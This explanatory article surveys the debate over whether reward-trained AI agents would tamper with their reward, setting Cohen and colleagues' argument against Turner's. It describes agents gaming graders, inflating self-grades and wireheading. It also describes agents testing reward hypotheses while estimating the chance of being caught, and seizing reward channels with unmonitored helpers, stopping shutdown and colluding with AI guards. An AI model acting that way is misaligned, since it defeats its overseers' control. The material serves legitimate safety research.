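# Whether AI agents trained with reward would seek or avoid tampering with it

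## What reward does in training, and what counts as tampering

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. An algorithm uses the scores to adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have long used the method on robots and game-playing programs, and developers now use it on the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers disagree about what a capable system would do if it could alter its score directly.

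Suppose a person trains a robot to put away trash by pressing a button each time a piece lands in the bin. Each press sends the training process a reward of 1. In time the robot learns that the button exists and what a press does. One side says that a capable enough agent would try to take control of the button. The other side says that the presses have shaped the robot into something that puts away trash, and that it might avoid pressing the button much as most people avoid heroin. A good part of the disagreement comes from what a reward does during training.

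### How a reward changes a policy

A policy is the trained system's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In modern systems it is usually a neural network: camera images or text go in, and a probability for each available action comes out. Write $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The reward signal is the number that the training process assigns to behaviour and uses to change those weights. Since an action can pay off late, algorithms generally work with the return, which adds up the rewards that follow an action and discounts the later ones:

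$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever comes to a return of 10.

Policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of algorithms, turn returns into learning with one rule. Once the agent has taken action $a$ in situation $s$ and collected the return $G$, the weights move like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

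The gradient at the end is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. The return determines how far to move them in that direction, and $\alpha$, the step size, scales every move. A return of zero leaves the weights unchanged, and a negative return makes the action less likely.

Suppose the robot can only pick up the trash or drive past it. The network has a score for each action, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to each and dividing by the sum. Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The robot picks up the trash and receives a reward of 1. The gradient is then +0.5 for the logit of that action and −0.5 for the other. With a step size of 1, the logits become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of picking up the trash rises to $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. A second rewarded pickup raises it to about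 0.82.

The reward multiplies the step in this calculation, but it is not an input to the policy. If an engineer threw the button away after training, the robot would go on putting away trash as before. Some designs do give the agent its past rewards as observations, and a clever agent may work out from other evidence where its rewards come from, but the update doesn't depend on either.

The rule also learns only from what the agent has done. If the robot never presses the button, the reward for pressing it has no effect on training. But suppose the robot has a 1 per cent chance of pressing the button and does so by accident. In a single step, a reward of 1 raises that chance to about 7 per cent, and a reward of 3 raises it to about 79 per cent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) predicts that an agent that finds an easy way to get high reward will not be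 inclined to stop. The arithmetic shows how this can happen even if the agent has no notion of reward.

Credit assignment is the step in learning that decides which earlier computations or actions a reward strengthens. The simplest policy-gradient methods do this crudely. They scale the update for every action in an episode by the return that followed it, whether or not the action helped, and rely on many episodes to average out the effect of irrelevant actions. Inside the network, the gradient is more selective, because it changes each weight according to how much that weight affects the probability of the action. When the robot is rewarded after going to the bin, the update strengthens the computation that sent it there, whether that computation was about trash or about the button. The argument that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal starts from the fact that the same update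 rule applies in both cases.

### Learning from reward and planning for it

The robot could instead be built with a model of the world that predicts what each course of action will lead to and how much reward will follow. It then picks the course with the highest predicted reward. If the model predicts, say, 40 rewards an hour from picking up trash and 3,600 from pressing the button once a second, the robot goes to the button at the first opportunity, even if it has never touched it before. It chooses actions by predicted reward because its builders wrote reward into its decision rule.

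*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves that manipulation is optimal for an agent whose reward depends on its observations rather than on the true state of the world, under a few assumptions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A manipulating action is always available and always yields 1, while honest work yields at most $r_{\text{task}}$ per step, which is less than 1. With discount factor $\gamma$, manipulating forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, while doing one step of honest work and acting optimally afterwards is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Manipulating is therefore better by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, however much the agent values future rewards.

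The result relies on the generous assumptions that manipulation never fails, has no downside, and that nobody ever removes the option. It also concerns the optimal policy for a given reward, which an actual training run may not reach.

The two sides often have different kinds of agent in mind. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines a reinforcement learning agent as any agent that optimizes a reward signal. Under that definition, an agent that can raise its observed reward by tampering has a reason to tamper. The essay *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* claims that a policy produced by current reinforcement learning methods does not necessarily act to maximize the reward function. The two claims are compatible, because an agent that optimizes reward may well have a motive to tamper, and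 training may still fail to produce such an agent.

Many real systems fall between the two robots. Some game-playing programs combine a learned network with an explicit search through future moves. A language model trained with policy gradients can reason in writing before it acts, which lets it compare plans, including by how well each would score. The planning then happens inside the policy, and no line of code specifies its goal. It takes experiment or argument to find out whether training produced a planner aimed at trash or at the button.

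### How language models come to be trained with reward

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of text, without being rewarded for actions. In the second stage, developers have the model write answers, let a grader score them, and apply a policy-gradient update or a similar one. The text so far is treated as the situation and the next token as the action. The grader may be a test suite that runs the model's code, a person, another language model, or a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Training with this kind of reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Often the grader gives only one score, at the end of the answer, and a plain policy-gradient update then credits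 every token with that score, whether the token was part of sound reasoning or a lucky guess.

Training reinforces behavior that exploits a grader's mistakes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that language models trained with RLHF frequently exploit flaws in the learned reward function by writing text that the function scores very highly but human raters think is bad.

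Pretraining also makes a language model different from the trash robot. A network that starts from random weights has no concept of reward for an update to strengthen. Before its first reward, a language model has typically been trained on textbooks on reinforcement learning, arguments about cheating on tests and stories about machines that seize their own controls. It can therefore produce thoughts about the grader from the start of reward training, and if they tend to come before high scores, the update can strengthen them like any others.

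### What counts as tampering

Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" to name a wide range of behaviour. Their running example is an office robot that cleans up messes. A robot rewarded for an office free of messes might cover them with something opaque or switch off its own vision, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans might make more of them. They also include an agent that exploits a memory bug in its reward function and a board-game player that interferes with the sensor counting its score. In each case the agent finds a solution that is valid in some literal sense but isn't what the designer meant. The term has stuck, but answering the button question requires separating the behaviours it covers.

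Specification gaming means getting a high score through an unintended solution while leaving the scoring mechanism alone. For example, a coding agent asked for a function that sorts lists may instead write a table of the exact answers the tests expect, and so pass the tests without changing them. The ImpossibleBench benchmark is designed to elicit this general kind of cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes the benchmark's coding tasks as having tests that contradict the task specifications, so an agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule.

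Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward signal, or the inputs to that process. The standard example is an agent that overwrites its reward function to always return the highest possible number. Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a capable agent could use it to maximize its score directly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists the places where an agent might interfere: the human feedback that trains the reward model, the observation that the reward model judges, the code that implements it, and the memory location that holds the resulting reward. Everitt and colleagues divide such cases into tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs, and they exclude gaming. They also count it as tampering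 when an agent prevents updates to its reward function, so an agent can tamper without seeking reward. For example, a trash robot that locked the button away to stop anyone retraining it would have tampered without collecting any reward.

Wireheading means getting reward by acting directly on the reward channel. The word goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever to stimulate themselves. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess does something similar if it covers its camera. Researchers use the word differently. Amodei and colleagues reserve it for cases where the agent physically replaces its objective, Everitt and colleagues use it for tampering with the reward program or its output, and Africa and Ting apply it to any manipulation of the measurement.

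Some cases are also hard to classify as either gaming or tampering. Africa and Ting give, as an example of ordinary reward hacking, a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that the object looked grasped. This looks like gaming because the camera worked and the code was intact. But the gripper also controlled what information reached the reward process, which is close to what Everitt and colleagues call input tampering. The label depends on whether the camera's line of sight counts as part of the scoring apparatus.

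A model is reward-seeking when its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, whether it pursues reward as an end or as a means to something else, such as getting deployed. A model that pads its answer because it believes the grader favours long, confident answers is seeking reward, even though it hasn't tampered with anything and the answer may be good. A model may also fill in the expected test answers out of a habit that training strengthened, with no thought of a grader, in which case it isn't seeking reward. Behaviour alone is therefore often not enough to identify the motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this difficulty.

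An experiment by Africa and Ting found a wide gap between reward and the quality of a model's answers. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. The models answered a question and then graded their own answer between 0 and 1, and in one version of the training, that grade was the reward. When Llama was trained this way to write one-sentence summaries of news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of the summaries was near 0.05. When the reward was an outside score instead, quality was about 0.20.

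Some of the inflation occurred even when training ignored the grade. On summaries, self-grades were about 0.92 above true quality when the reward depended on them, and about 0.55 above when the model graded itself but training ignored the grade. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where right answers are clear, the inflation was about 0.20 when the reward depended on the grade and roughly zero or below when it did not. Mistral kept 75 per cent accuracy on single-digit arithmetic while inflating its grades, so it did not have to give up the task to get the easy reward.

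Africa and Ting call this wireheading, which is a fair description of the behaviour. But the experimenters had given the models a way to raise their own reward. Writing down a high grade was already something the models ordinarily did, and each high grade brought a large multiplier, so training made high grades more likely, just as in the two-action example. This could happen without either model thinking about reward, let alone preferring it to a good summary. The trash robot, by contrast, would have to leave its work for a button it has never pressed, and something already in its policy would have to make it do so.

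## The case that advanced agents will intervene in their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent could go to a button it has never pressed because it is unsure what its rewards are about. They analyse an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and Cohen and colleagues find that no observation can refute this conclusion. An agent that reaches it has a reason to take control of the channel that delivers the reward.

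The agent in this argument plans its actions, and its decision rule explicitly includes reward. It is still unclear which part of the world the agent will act on to get that reward.

### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

Cohen explained the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. It starts with a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the resulting number as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it must learn how its actions change its reward.

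The box removes a problem that usually comes up early in discussions of AI goals, that nobody knows how to measure what people want. The agent still goes wrong even though the box's measure is perfect. For this reason Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming". He thinks the well-known example of a boat in a video game that collects items instead of finishing the race suggests that a more careful choice of reward would have solved the problem. His claim covers carefully chosen rewards too, because every reward has to reach the agent through some physical system.

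Cohen argues that nobody has a convincing proposal for how an instruction in words, such as "make the world better", would enter the program that selects an agent's actions and make it do what the words mean. Language models do follow instructions in words, but developers train them to do so partly with scores from graders, and those scores also pass through a physical system.

Suppose the box has shown 0.62, 0.65 and 0.70 on three successive days, and the agent has received exactly those rewards. Two kinds of hypothesis explain this. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box. A proximal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera records, or the number sent down a certain wire. Cohen takes the terms from the problem of distal content, a philosophical puzzle about what makes a thought concern a distant object rather than the nearer signals that always carry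 information about it.

More data of the same kind cannot separate the two. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the agent has seen some data:

$$\frac{P(\text{proximal}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{distal}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{proximal})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{distal})}\times\frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})}$$

As long as nothing comes between the camera and the box, both hypotheses predict every reward equally well. The middle ratio is then 1, so the odds do not change. An agent that begins with odds of one to nine against the proximal hypothesis still has those odds after a million rewards.

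The agent can test the distal hypothesis, that its reward is the number on the box, against the proximal hypothesis, that its reward is the number its camera sees. It writes a 1 on a piece of paper and holds it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.7. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.7 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The reward is 1, because the equipment passes on whatever the camera sees. Cohen and Hutter explain in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that the agent now remembers a reward that didn't match the box, so it drops the distal hypothesis and concentrates on the number its camera sees. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a variant in which an agent rewarded when its camera detects a smile glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera.

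The experiment can only end with the paper producing a reward of 1, even if the builders regard the box as the real goal. If they notice the paper and send a correction, the correction also reaches the agent as a signal, so the agent can again consider whether the signal itself is what matters.

### What kind of agent would run the test

Cohen and colleagues make six assumptions. Under the first four, an advanced agent tests the two hypotheses and accepts the proximal one. The fifth and sixth concern how likely the agent is to seize and keep control of its reward.

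The first assumption is that the agent forms hypotheses about its goal at least as well as a person does. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game testing guesses about what might earn reward there, then use the rest to exploit what it has found. If people can think of the camera as a possible source of reward, an agent this good at guessing should too.

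A policy that has only learned a routine would violate this assumption. Cohen accepts that such a policy could do well at some narrow tasks without reasoning about what it is supposed to achieve. A robot trained to put away trash in one building could be like this. But he expects routines to fall short in difficult and economically valuable work, where an agent has to find out what the job requires as it goes.

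The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. An agent that always acted on its most probable hypothesis would violate this assumption. If it put the odds at nine to one in favour of the box hypothesis, it would act on that hypothesis forever and never test the camera hypothesis. It would also never check a doubtful map before a long drive, which is one reason to expect developers to move away from such agents. Cohen thinks normal progress in reinforcement learning will produce agents that value information unless someone makes a special effort to avoid it. But he warns that the assumption need not hold. He has designed an agent that violates it, and he thinks that agent could be safe for that reason.

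The third assumption is that the agent has no overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis. Since past rewards fit both hypotheses, the odds between them depend on how plausible the agent found each one before it saw any data. Cohen's example of a violation is a chess-playing agent. The distal hypothesis, "I get reward when I win", is very simple. The proximal hypothesis explains the same rewards with a planet, a computer on that planet and a program that evaluates the game. Cohen expects a chess agent to find this so implausible that it would spend no effort testing it. An agent that works with computers and cameras already has to model them in detail, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

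A common way to make this precise is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra binary digit needed to write it down. A proximal hypothesis three digits longer than the distal one then starts out eight times less likely, and one 30 digits longer starts out about a billion times less likely. The difference is something like 30 digits for the chess agent and may be closer to three for an agent that manages a data centre.

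Engineers could try to create the bias on purpose. One of the interviewers at Hear This Idea suggested holding paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the engineers would need some signal for "this doesn't count", such as a button. The agent could then revise the proximal hypothesis to say that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. This exception makes the proximal hypothesis a little longer and leaves the distal one unchanged. Cohen allows that enough interventions like this might make the proximal hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to find out whether the approach is reasonable.

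### When a test pays

The fourth assumption is that the agent loses little reward by experimenting. How small the loss must be depends on how far ahead the agent plans, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose the agent assigns the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.1. Honest work keeps the box at 0.7, so the agent receives a reward of 0.7 per step under either hypothesis. If it holds up the paper instead, it receives 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis is right. If the distal hypothesis is right, it receives whatever the box shows while it neglects its work, say 0. Without testing which hypothesis is right, the agent would choose to work, because committing to the paper would give it an average reward of only 0.1 per step.

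A test lets it choose after it knows the answer. Say the test costs 0.2 in lost reward and the agent will act for $N$ more steps. By its own estimate there is a 90 per cent chance that the paper does nothing, in which case it goes back to work having lost 0.2. There is a 10 per cent chance that the paper works, and then it gains an extra 0.3 on every later step. The expected gain from testing is

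$$0.1 \times 0.3 \times N - 0.2 = 0.03N - 0.2$$

This is positive once $N$ reaches 7. An agent that cares about five more steps expects to lose 0.05 by testing, while one that cares about 1,000 more expects to gain 29.8. Testing increases expected reward when $N$ exceeds the reward given up to run the test divided by the product of the hypothesis's probability and the extra reward per step. If the other numbers stay fixed, the required horizon changes with the probability as follows.

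| Probability of the proximal hypothesis | Later steps needed before a test pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 667 |
| One in a billion | About 667 million |

In a similar example, Cohen says an agent shouldn't bother to test two hypotheses if one is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards. It should test them if they are comparably plausible and it will be acting for a long time.

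Discounting has the same effect as a short horizon. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the later steps together are worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ full steps. For $\gamma = 0.8$ that is 4, which is too few to justify the test, and for $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 9, which is enough. Cohen treats a myopic agent, one that cares only about rewards in the near future, as violating the assumption that experiments sacrifice little reward, because a test takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about.

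The calculation leaves out the chance that the operators catch the agent testing. Suppose they do so with probability $q$ and then switch it off for good. Each later step is worth 0.7 on average without the test and 0.73 with it, but only if the agent isn't caught. Testing can then raise the agent's expected reward only if $(1-q)\times 0.73$ is more than 0.7, which requires $q$ to be below about 4 per cent. Above that level a longer horizon doesn't help, because it increases the possible loss as well as the possible gain. Cohen's general answer is that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little expected reward, which in this case would have to be one that people are very unlikely to notice or to mind.

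### Getting control and keeping it

An agent that has confirmed the proximal hypothesis also needs a way to intervene in its reward, so the fifth assumption is that at least one of the actions open to it would succeed. The Towards AI blog post *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* gives the reasoning that if nobody can find a theoretical argument that a feat is impossible, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve it. The post repeats an example from the paper, which the paper itself calls crude. An agent with an internet connection sets up unmonitored helpers, and one of them buys, steals or builds a robot that replaces the human operator and gives the agent high reward.

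Some agents, such as a chess program that can only output moves, lack the actions needed to intervene in their reward. Cohen has proposed a way to use a far more capable agent under similar limits. The agent and a human operator share a sealed room, and the agent can only put text on a screen. The operator asks questions and rewards good answers. The episode ends before the operator leaves, and the agent cares only about reward within the episode. It might manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but it gains nothing from effects outside the room after the episode ends. It can still learn from all earlier episodes, because how far ahead an agent cares about reward doesn't limit how much past experience it can learn from. The drawback is that the agent's answers are useful only to the extent that the operator understands them.

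The sixth assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest that can be won. People would try to stop the agent from seizing its reward channel, so it would have to beat them. The assumption wouldn't hold for an agent no more capable than its opponents.

Cohen doubts that people could rely on other AI systems as guards. If the guards are also long-term planners trained with reward, they too would intervene in their own reward if they could. A more advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them if they simply let it proceed. He expects two equally strong agents to cooperate as well, since a defence against comets, for example, would protect the rewards of both. If designers gave one agent the goal of defeating the other, he thinks the balance would last only until one of them gained an advantage. These replies depend on the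 guards also satisfying the earlier assumptions, since a guard that cared only about the next minute would gain little from a promise of reward forever.

Cohen and colleagues expect even an agent whose camera already sees a 1 at every step to go on acquiring resources, because it can always make its future reward a little more certain. Cohen's example is an agent that can raise its chance of getting maximal reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. If failure would mean losing everything, the improvement raises its expected reward by $9\times10^{-7}$ of all the reward at stake. That is less than a thousandth of one reward over 1,000 steps, but 900,000 rewards over a trillion steps. Cohen and Hutter name asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the dangers to the camera. More energy can always reduce these dangers further, but people need some of that energy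 to grow food.

Cohen's interviewers asked whether such an agent would prefer something easier, such as changing the reward stored in its own memory. He answered that it might, but that it would expect people to notice and shut it down, so the change would bring lasting reward only if the agent also stopped them. He also contrasts the agent with a heroin addict, because its stimulus would not impair it and it could go on planning effectively.

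The agent's pursuit of resources depends on it maximizing reward exactly over a very long future. An agent designed to stop at a 99 per cent chance of reward would cover its camera and take some precautions, but it would not deal with the asteroids. An agent with a horizon of a week would also have little reason to deal with them. Penalizing the agent for using energy may not help, however. If the penalty is part of the reward, the agent receives it through the same camera, and an agent that controls the camera can avoid it.

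Cohen doubts that a milder version of the argument applies to moderately advanced agents. He expects people to switch off an agent that can't take over as soon as it does anything that looks bad, so an agent planning for long-term reward would behave well. Good behaviour in weaker agents is therefore poor evidence against his theory, which predicts it. This prediction assumes that someone is watching, however. Where nobody checks the reward channel, a fairly weak agent could tamper without risk, so its behaviour there would be informative. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, extend the argument from reinforcement learning agents to long-term planning agents in general. They think that tests of sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to reveal the danger, and propose that developers should not be permitted to build such agents.

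Cohen and colleagues discuss five remedies, and Cohen prefers imitation learning, in which a system predicts what a person would do and does that. No person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that tried to would have clearly mispredicted human behaviour. A quantilizer imitates only a person's better actions, for example by choosing among the top 10 per cent of their likely actions as ranked by reward. Cohen worries that an imitator is never completely certain what a person would do. If it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to plans that no human would follow, a quantilizer that selects the best one-in-a-trillion outcome can still choose those plans, and is in effect an ordinary maximizer. A risk-averse agent judges each plan by the worst prediction among the models that fit its past, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. Cohen thinks it would avoid radically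 new actions and might still come to outperform its mentor. He finds it hard to imagine an agent concerned only with the next hour taking over the world, but he notes that it might break the clock that ends the hour, so the safe horizon depends on how long that would take. He is less hopeful about inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent watches people act and infers their goal. The agent sees those actions through some recording, so it could hypothesize that people's goal was to have humanlike actions entered into the machine. Cohen concedes only that such an agent might find this hypothesis less plausible from the start.

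### The argument without the word "reward"

Some critics object that reward is a tool for selecting policies, and that a trained system need not want it or even know about it. When his interviewers raised this, Cohen suggested dropping the word "reward". An agent that faces a series of new video games needs some observation it can use to judge how it is doing, such as the score on the screen. He defines reward as any observation that the agent's algorithm treats as evidence about its goal. The observation has to reach the agent physically, so an agent with enough power can interfere with it. His example is an assistant whose user sometimes says "perfect, that's great". If the assistant uses the remark to learn what it should be doing, it has to consider whether its goal is to satisfy the user or to have its microphone pick up those words.

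This definition extends the argument to agents that never see the number used to update their weights. A coding agent, for example, reads test results and treats a failure as a sign that it hasn't yet done what the user wants. It may also be able to edit the tests. On Cohen's account, the test results are goal information, and the agent faces the same two hypotheses about them as the agent with the camera.

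The argument applies less clearly to an agent that receives no information about its goal after training. Cohen discusses a game in which the agent must reach a star that has always been on the right of the screen. When the star moves to the left, a trained agent might keep going right, because its past rewards were consistent with both reaching the star and going right. Cohen thinks a capable agent would instead try one goal, see whether reward followed and adjust. He concedes that in some experiments the agent can't do this because it no longer sees any reward, and he expects such agents to be of limited use in some settings. But an agent that has stopped looking for evidence about its goal also has no reason to test whether that goal is the reward itself.

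Cohen thinks that part of the dispute is about vocabulary. He describes a chess agent as believing that reward comes from winning, while a critic would say it simply wants to win, and he regards the two descriptions as equivalent. He prefers his own because it draws attention to the enormous bias such an agent needs towards one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. He also thinks that no agent could become far better than people at getting reward without trying to get it. In his view, the only reason evolution produced humans who don't pursue reproductive success directly is that it is a slow and crude optimizer.

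A doctor has this kind of bias when she treats a thermometer reading as evidence about a patient's fever. If she dipped the thermometer in cold water, she would conclude that its reading was wrong about the patient. The agent with the paper draws the opposite conclusion because it chooses actions to maximize predicted reward, and it has learned from the paper how to predict reward better. An agent that cared about the state of the world, and used the number only as a clue to it, would respond as the doctor does. Its past rewards alone could not have given it that attitude, since they fit both hypotheses equally well. The attitude would have to come from what the agent had learned before those rewards, or from how training turned them into a policy.

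## The case that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on reinforcement learning theory, argues that training usually gives an agent something like the doctor's attitude. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022), he claims that a robot rewarded for putting away trash will mostly come to care about trash, because each reward strengthens the thinking that led to it, and the robot was mostly thinking about trash. Cohen's agent treats its past rewards as clues to a goal it doesn't yet know, whereas Turner expects the robot's rewards to have already given it things to pursue by the time it understands the button.

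### Three claims about reward

Nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning implies that a trained policy tries to maximize reward. A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and Turner thinks many experts take this to mean that the trained policy has that aim. He believed this himself through his doctorate.

Olli Järviniemi admitted making this mistake in his review of the essay on the forum where Turner posted it. He later withdrew the review, then restored it with a clarification. He thinks the essay's basic point is fully compatible with reward-seeking, and he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely.

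Turner also recounts a disagreement with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who gave a talk presenting trained agents as reward maximizers and then cited Cohen and colleagues. Another commenter suggested that Bengio might have meant that the training procedure searches for a policy with high reward, which Turner doesn't dispute. Turner was fairly sure Bengio meant that the trained policies themselves are reward maximizers.

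Turner next claims that a reward function is not a utility function. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Engineers often read rewards this way, as if a reward of 1 meant that binned trash is worth 1. Turner regards rewards as a reinforcement schedule, a plan for which behaviour to strengthen and by how much. Tripling every number in a utility function doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximizes it. Tripling the rewards in policy-gradient training triples the size of every update, which in the earlier example was the difference between a 7 per cent and a 79 per cent chance of pressing the button again. Turner's own example is reward shaping, in which engineers add small rewards for progress towards a goal. A trainer who gives the robot 0.1 for approaching the bin doesn't think that approaching bins is good in itself.

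Some philosophers give reward a larger role than this. In a 2026 talk on what reward corresponds to in people, De Font Reaulx describes two competing demands on it, that it be simple enough to match the signals people are born with and that it be something of basic value that a person tries to achieve. *Two Notions of a Goal* (December 2025) agrees with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but denies that reward merely shapes their dispositions. People are born wanting very few particular states of the world and learn to want the rest from feedback, so the essay distinguishes the states an agent aims at from the measure of success by which it acquires those aims. This disagreement has little effect on the button question, since both accounts predict an agent that doesn't pursue reward for its own sake.

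Finally, Turner predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents, whose policies are neural networks, will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". This prediction could be wrong even if he is right about definitions and utility functions.

To make the prediction precise, Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. For example, it would rather be rewarded for eating pizza without eating any than eat the pizza and get no reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. A robot that pressed the button by accident, and kept pressing because each press strengthened the habit, could count as a reward optimizer without valuing anything. Turner's arguments are mostly about values, and he addresses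 the accidental habit separately.

### How a reward strengthens a thought

Turner explains the mechanism with the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The taste of the first bite triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends", "the pizza shop is nearby" and the routine for taking out a wallet at a cash register. The person is then more likely to have these thoughts and act on them in similar situations. Because none of these thoughts is about reward, the person becomes keener on friends and pizza but not on reward itself.

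Suppose the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding". Credit assignment would strengthen that thought too, and the person would more often act to get reward. Turner accepts that enough updates of this kind could lead to wireheading. But the person still had to think about the shop and the food to get to the pizza, so the update would strengthen those thoughts too.

Turner replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" in his trash robot example, because he thinks "reward" suggests something pleasant that anyone would want. The robot has learned rules such as "if trash is near the centre of view, grab it", and each press of the cognition-updater button has strengthened them. The robot then discovers what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but Turner asks why the robot would want that, since its training has strengthened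 thoughts about trash and never thoughts about getting updated.

A toy model makes the argument more exact. Suppose two thoughts can push the robot towards the bin, one about getting trash put away and one about getting the button pressed. Let $x_i$ be how active thought $i$ is, and $w_i$ how strongly it pushes the robot towards whatever it is about. The logit for going to the bin is the sum of $w_i x_i$ over the two thoughts, and the logit for driving past is 0. After a rewarded trip, the policy-gradient rule changes each weight by

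$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,G\,(1-p)\,x_i$$

where $p$ is the probability the robot already gave to going to the bin. A thought that was silent during the trip has $x_i = 0$, and its weight doesn't change. If both weights start at zero, they grow in proportion to how active the two thoughts were.

Suppose training continues until the trash thought has a weight of 3. The robot then gets access to the button and must choose between it and the trash, with both thoughts fully active. If the button thought was inactive throughout training, the robot chooses the trash about 95 per cent of the time. If the button thought was a fifth as active as the trash thought, its weight is 0.6 and the robot chooses the trash about 92 per cent of the time. If the two were equally active, the robot chooses the trash half the time. The rewards were the same in each case, so the difference comes entirely from how active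 the button thought was when the robot received them.

In November 2022, Turner corrected his description of how reward changes real networks. He had written that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he now says this isn't true in general. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and an update can create new computations as well as strengthen old ones. His example is a person who learns not to buy pizza when mostly full. He still expects updates that use existing concepts to happen more easily. An animal that already runs from wolves can readily learn to run from large furry animals after a frightening encounter with a bear.

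This correction weakens the argument somewhat. If training can create new thoughts, a network that starts without any thought of reward may still acquire one. Turner's case then depends on thoughts of reward forming only after other thoughts have become strong.

### The drug on the other side of the world

Some theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that an algorithm will eventually find the policy with the highest reward. If pressing the button yields more reward than picking up trash, that policy presses the button, regardless of how the robot made decisions early in training. Turner answers that real training doesn't meet the conditions of these theorems.

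He uses value iteration as his example. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate $V(s)$ of how much future reward each situation $s$ offers. It repeatedly updates every entry from its neighbours:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\,\right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, and $s'$ is the situation it leads to. Suppose a person gets a reward of 1 per step by staying at home, which is worth 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. A drug worth 1,000 is ten steps away, and the journey gives no reward. After one update, the place next to the drug has a value of 900. The value spreads back one step with each further update, and after ten updates in total it reaches home, where it is about 349. Because this is more than 10, the person sets off to take the drug, even though they have never tried it.

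Turner says that if this described real learners, a person's learning algorithm could force them to become an addict. The calculation works because value iteration uses the outcome of every action, given in advance, and updates every entry in the table. Agents that learn by trial and error don't have this information, so the corresponding theorems generally assume that they keep trying every action in every situation. An agent that did so in the real world would soon kill itself. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, using the example of an agent dropping an anvil on its own head. Sensible agents try only some of the actions available to them, so they may never try the drug.

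The theorems therefore can't show that a trained agent will wirehead. But an agent might reason its way to wireheading, as Cohen's agent does when it decides to hold up the paper for the first time. Byrnes said he would soften Turner's conclusion from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "the agent won't necessarily try".

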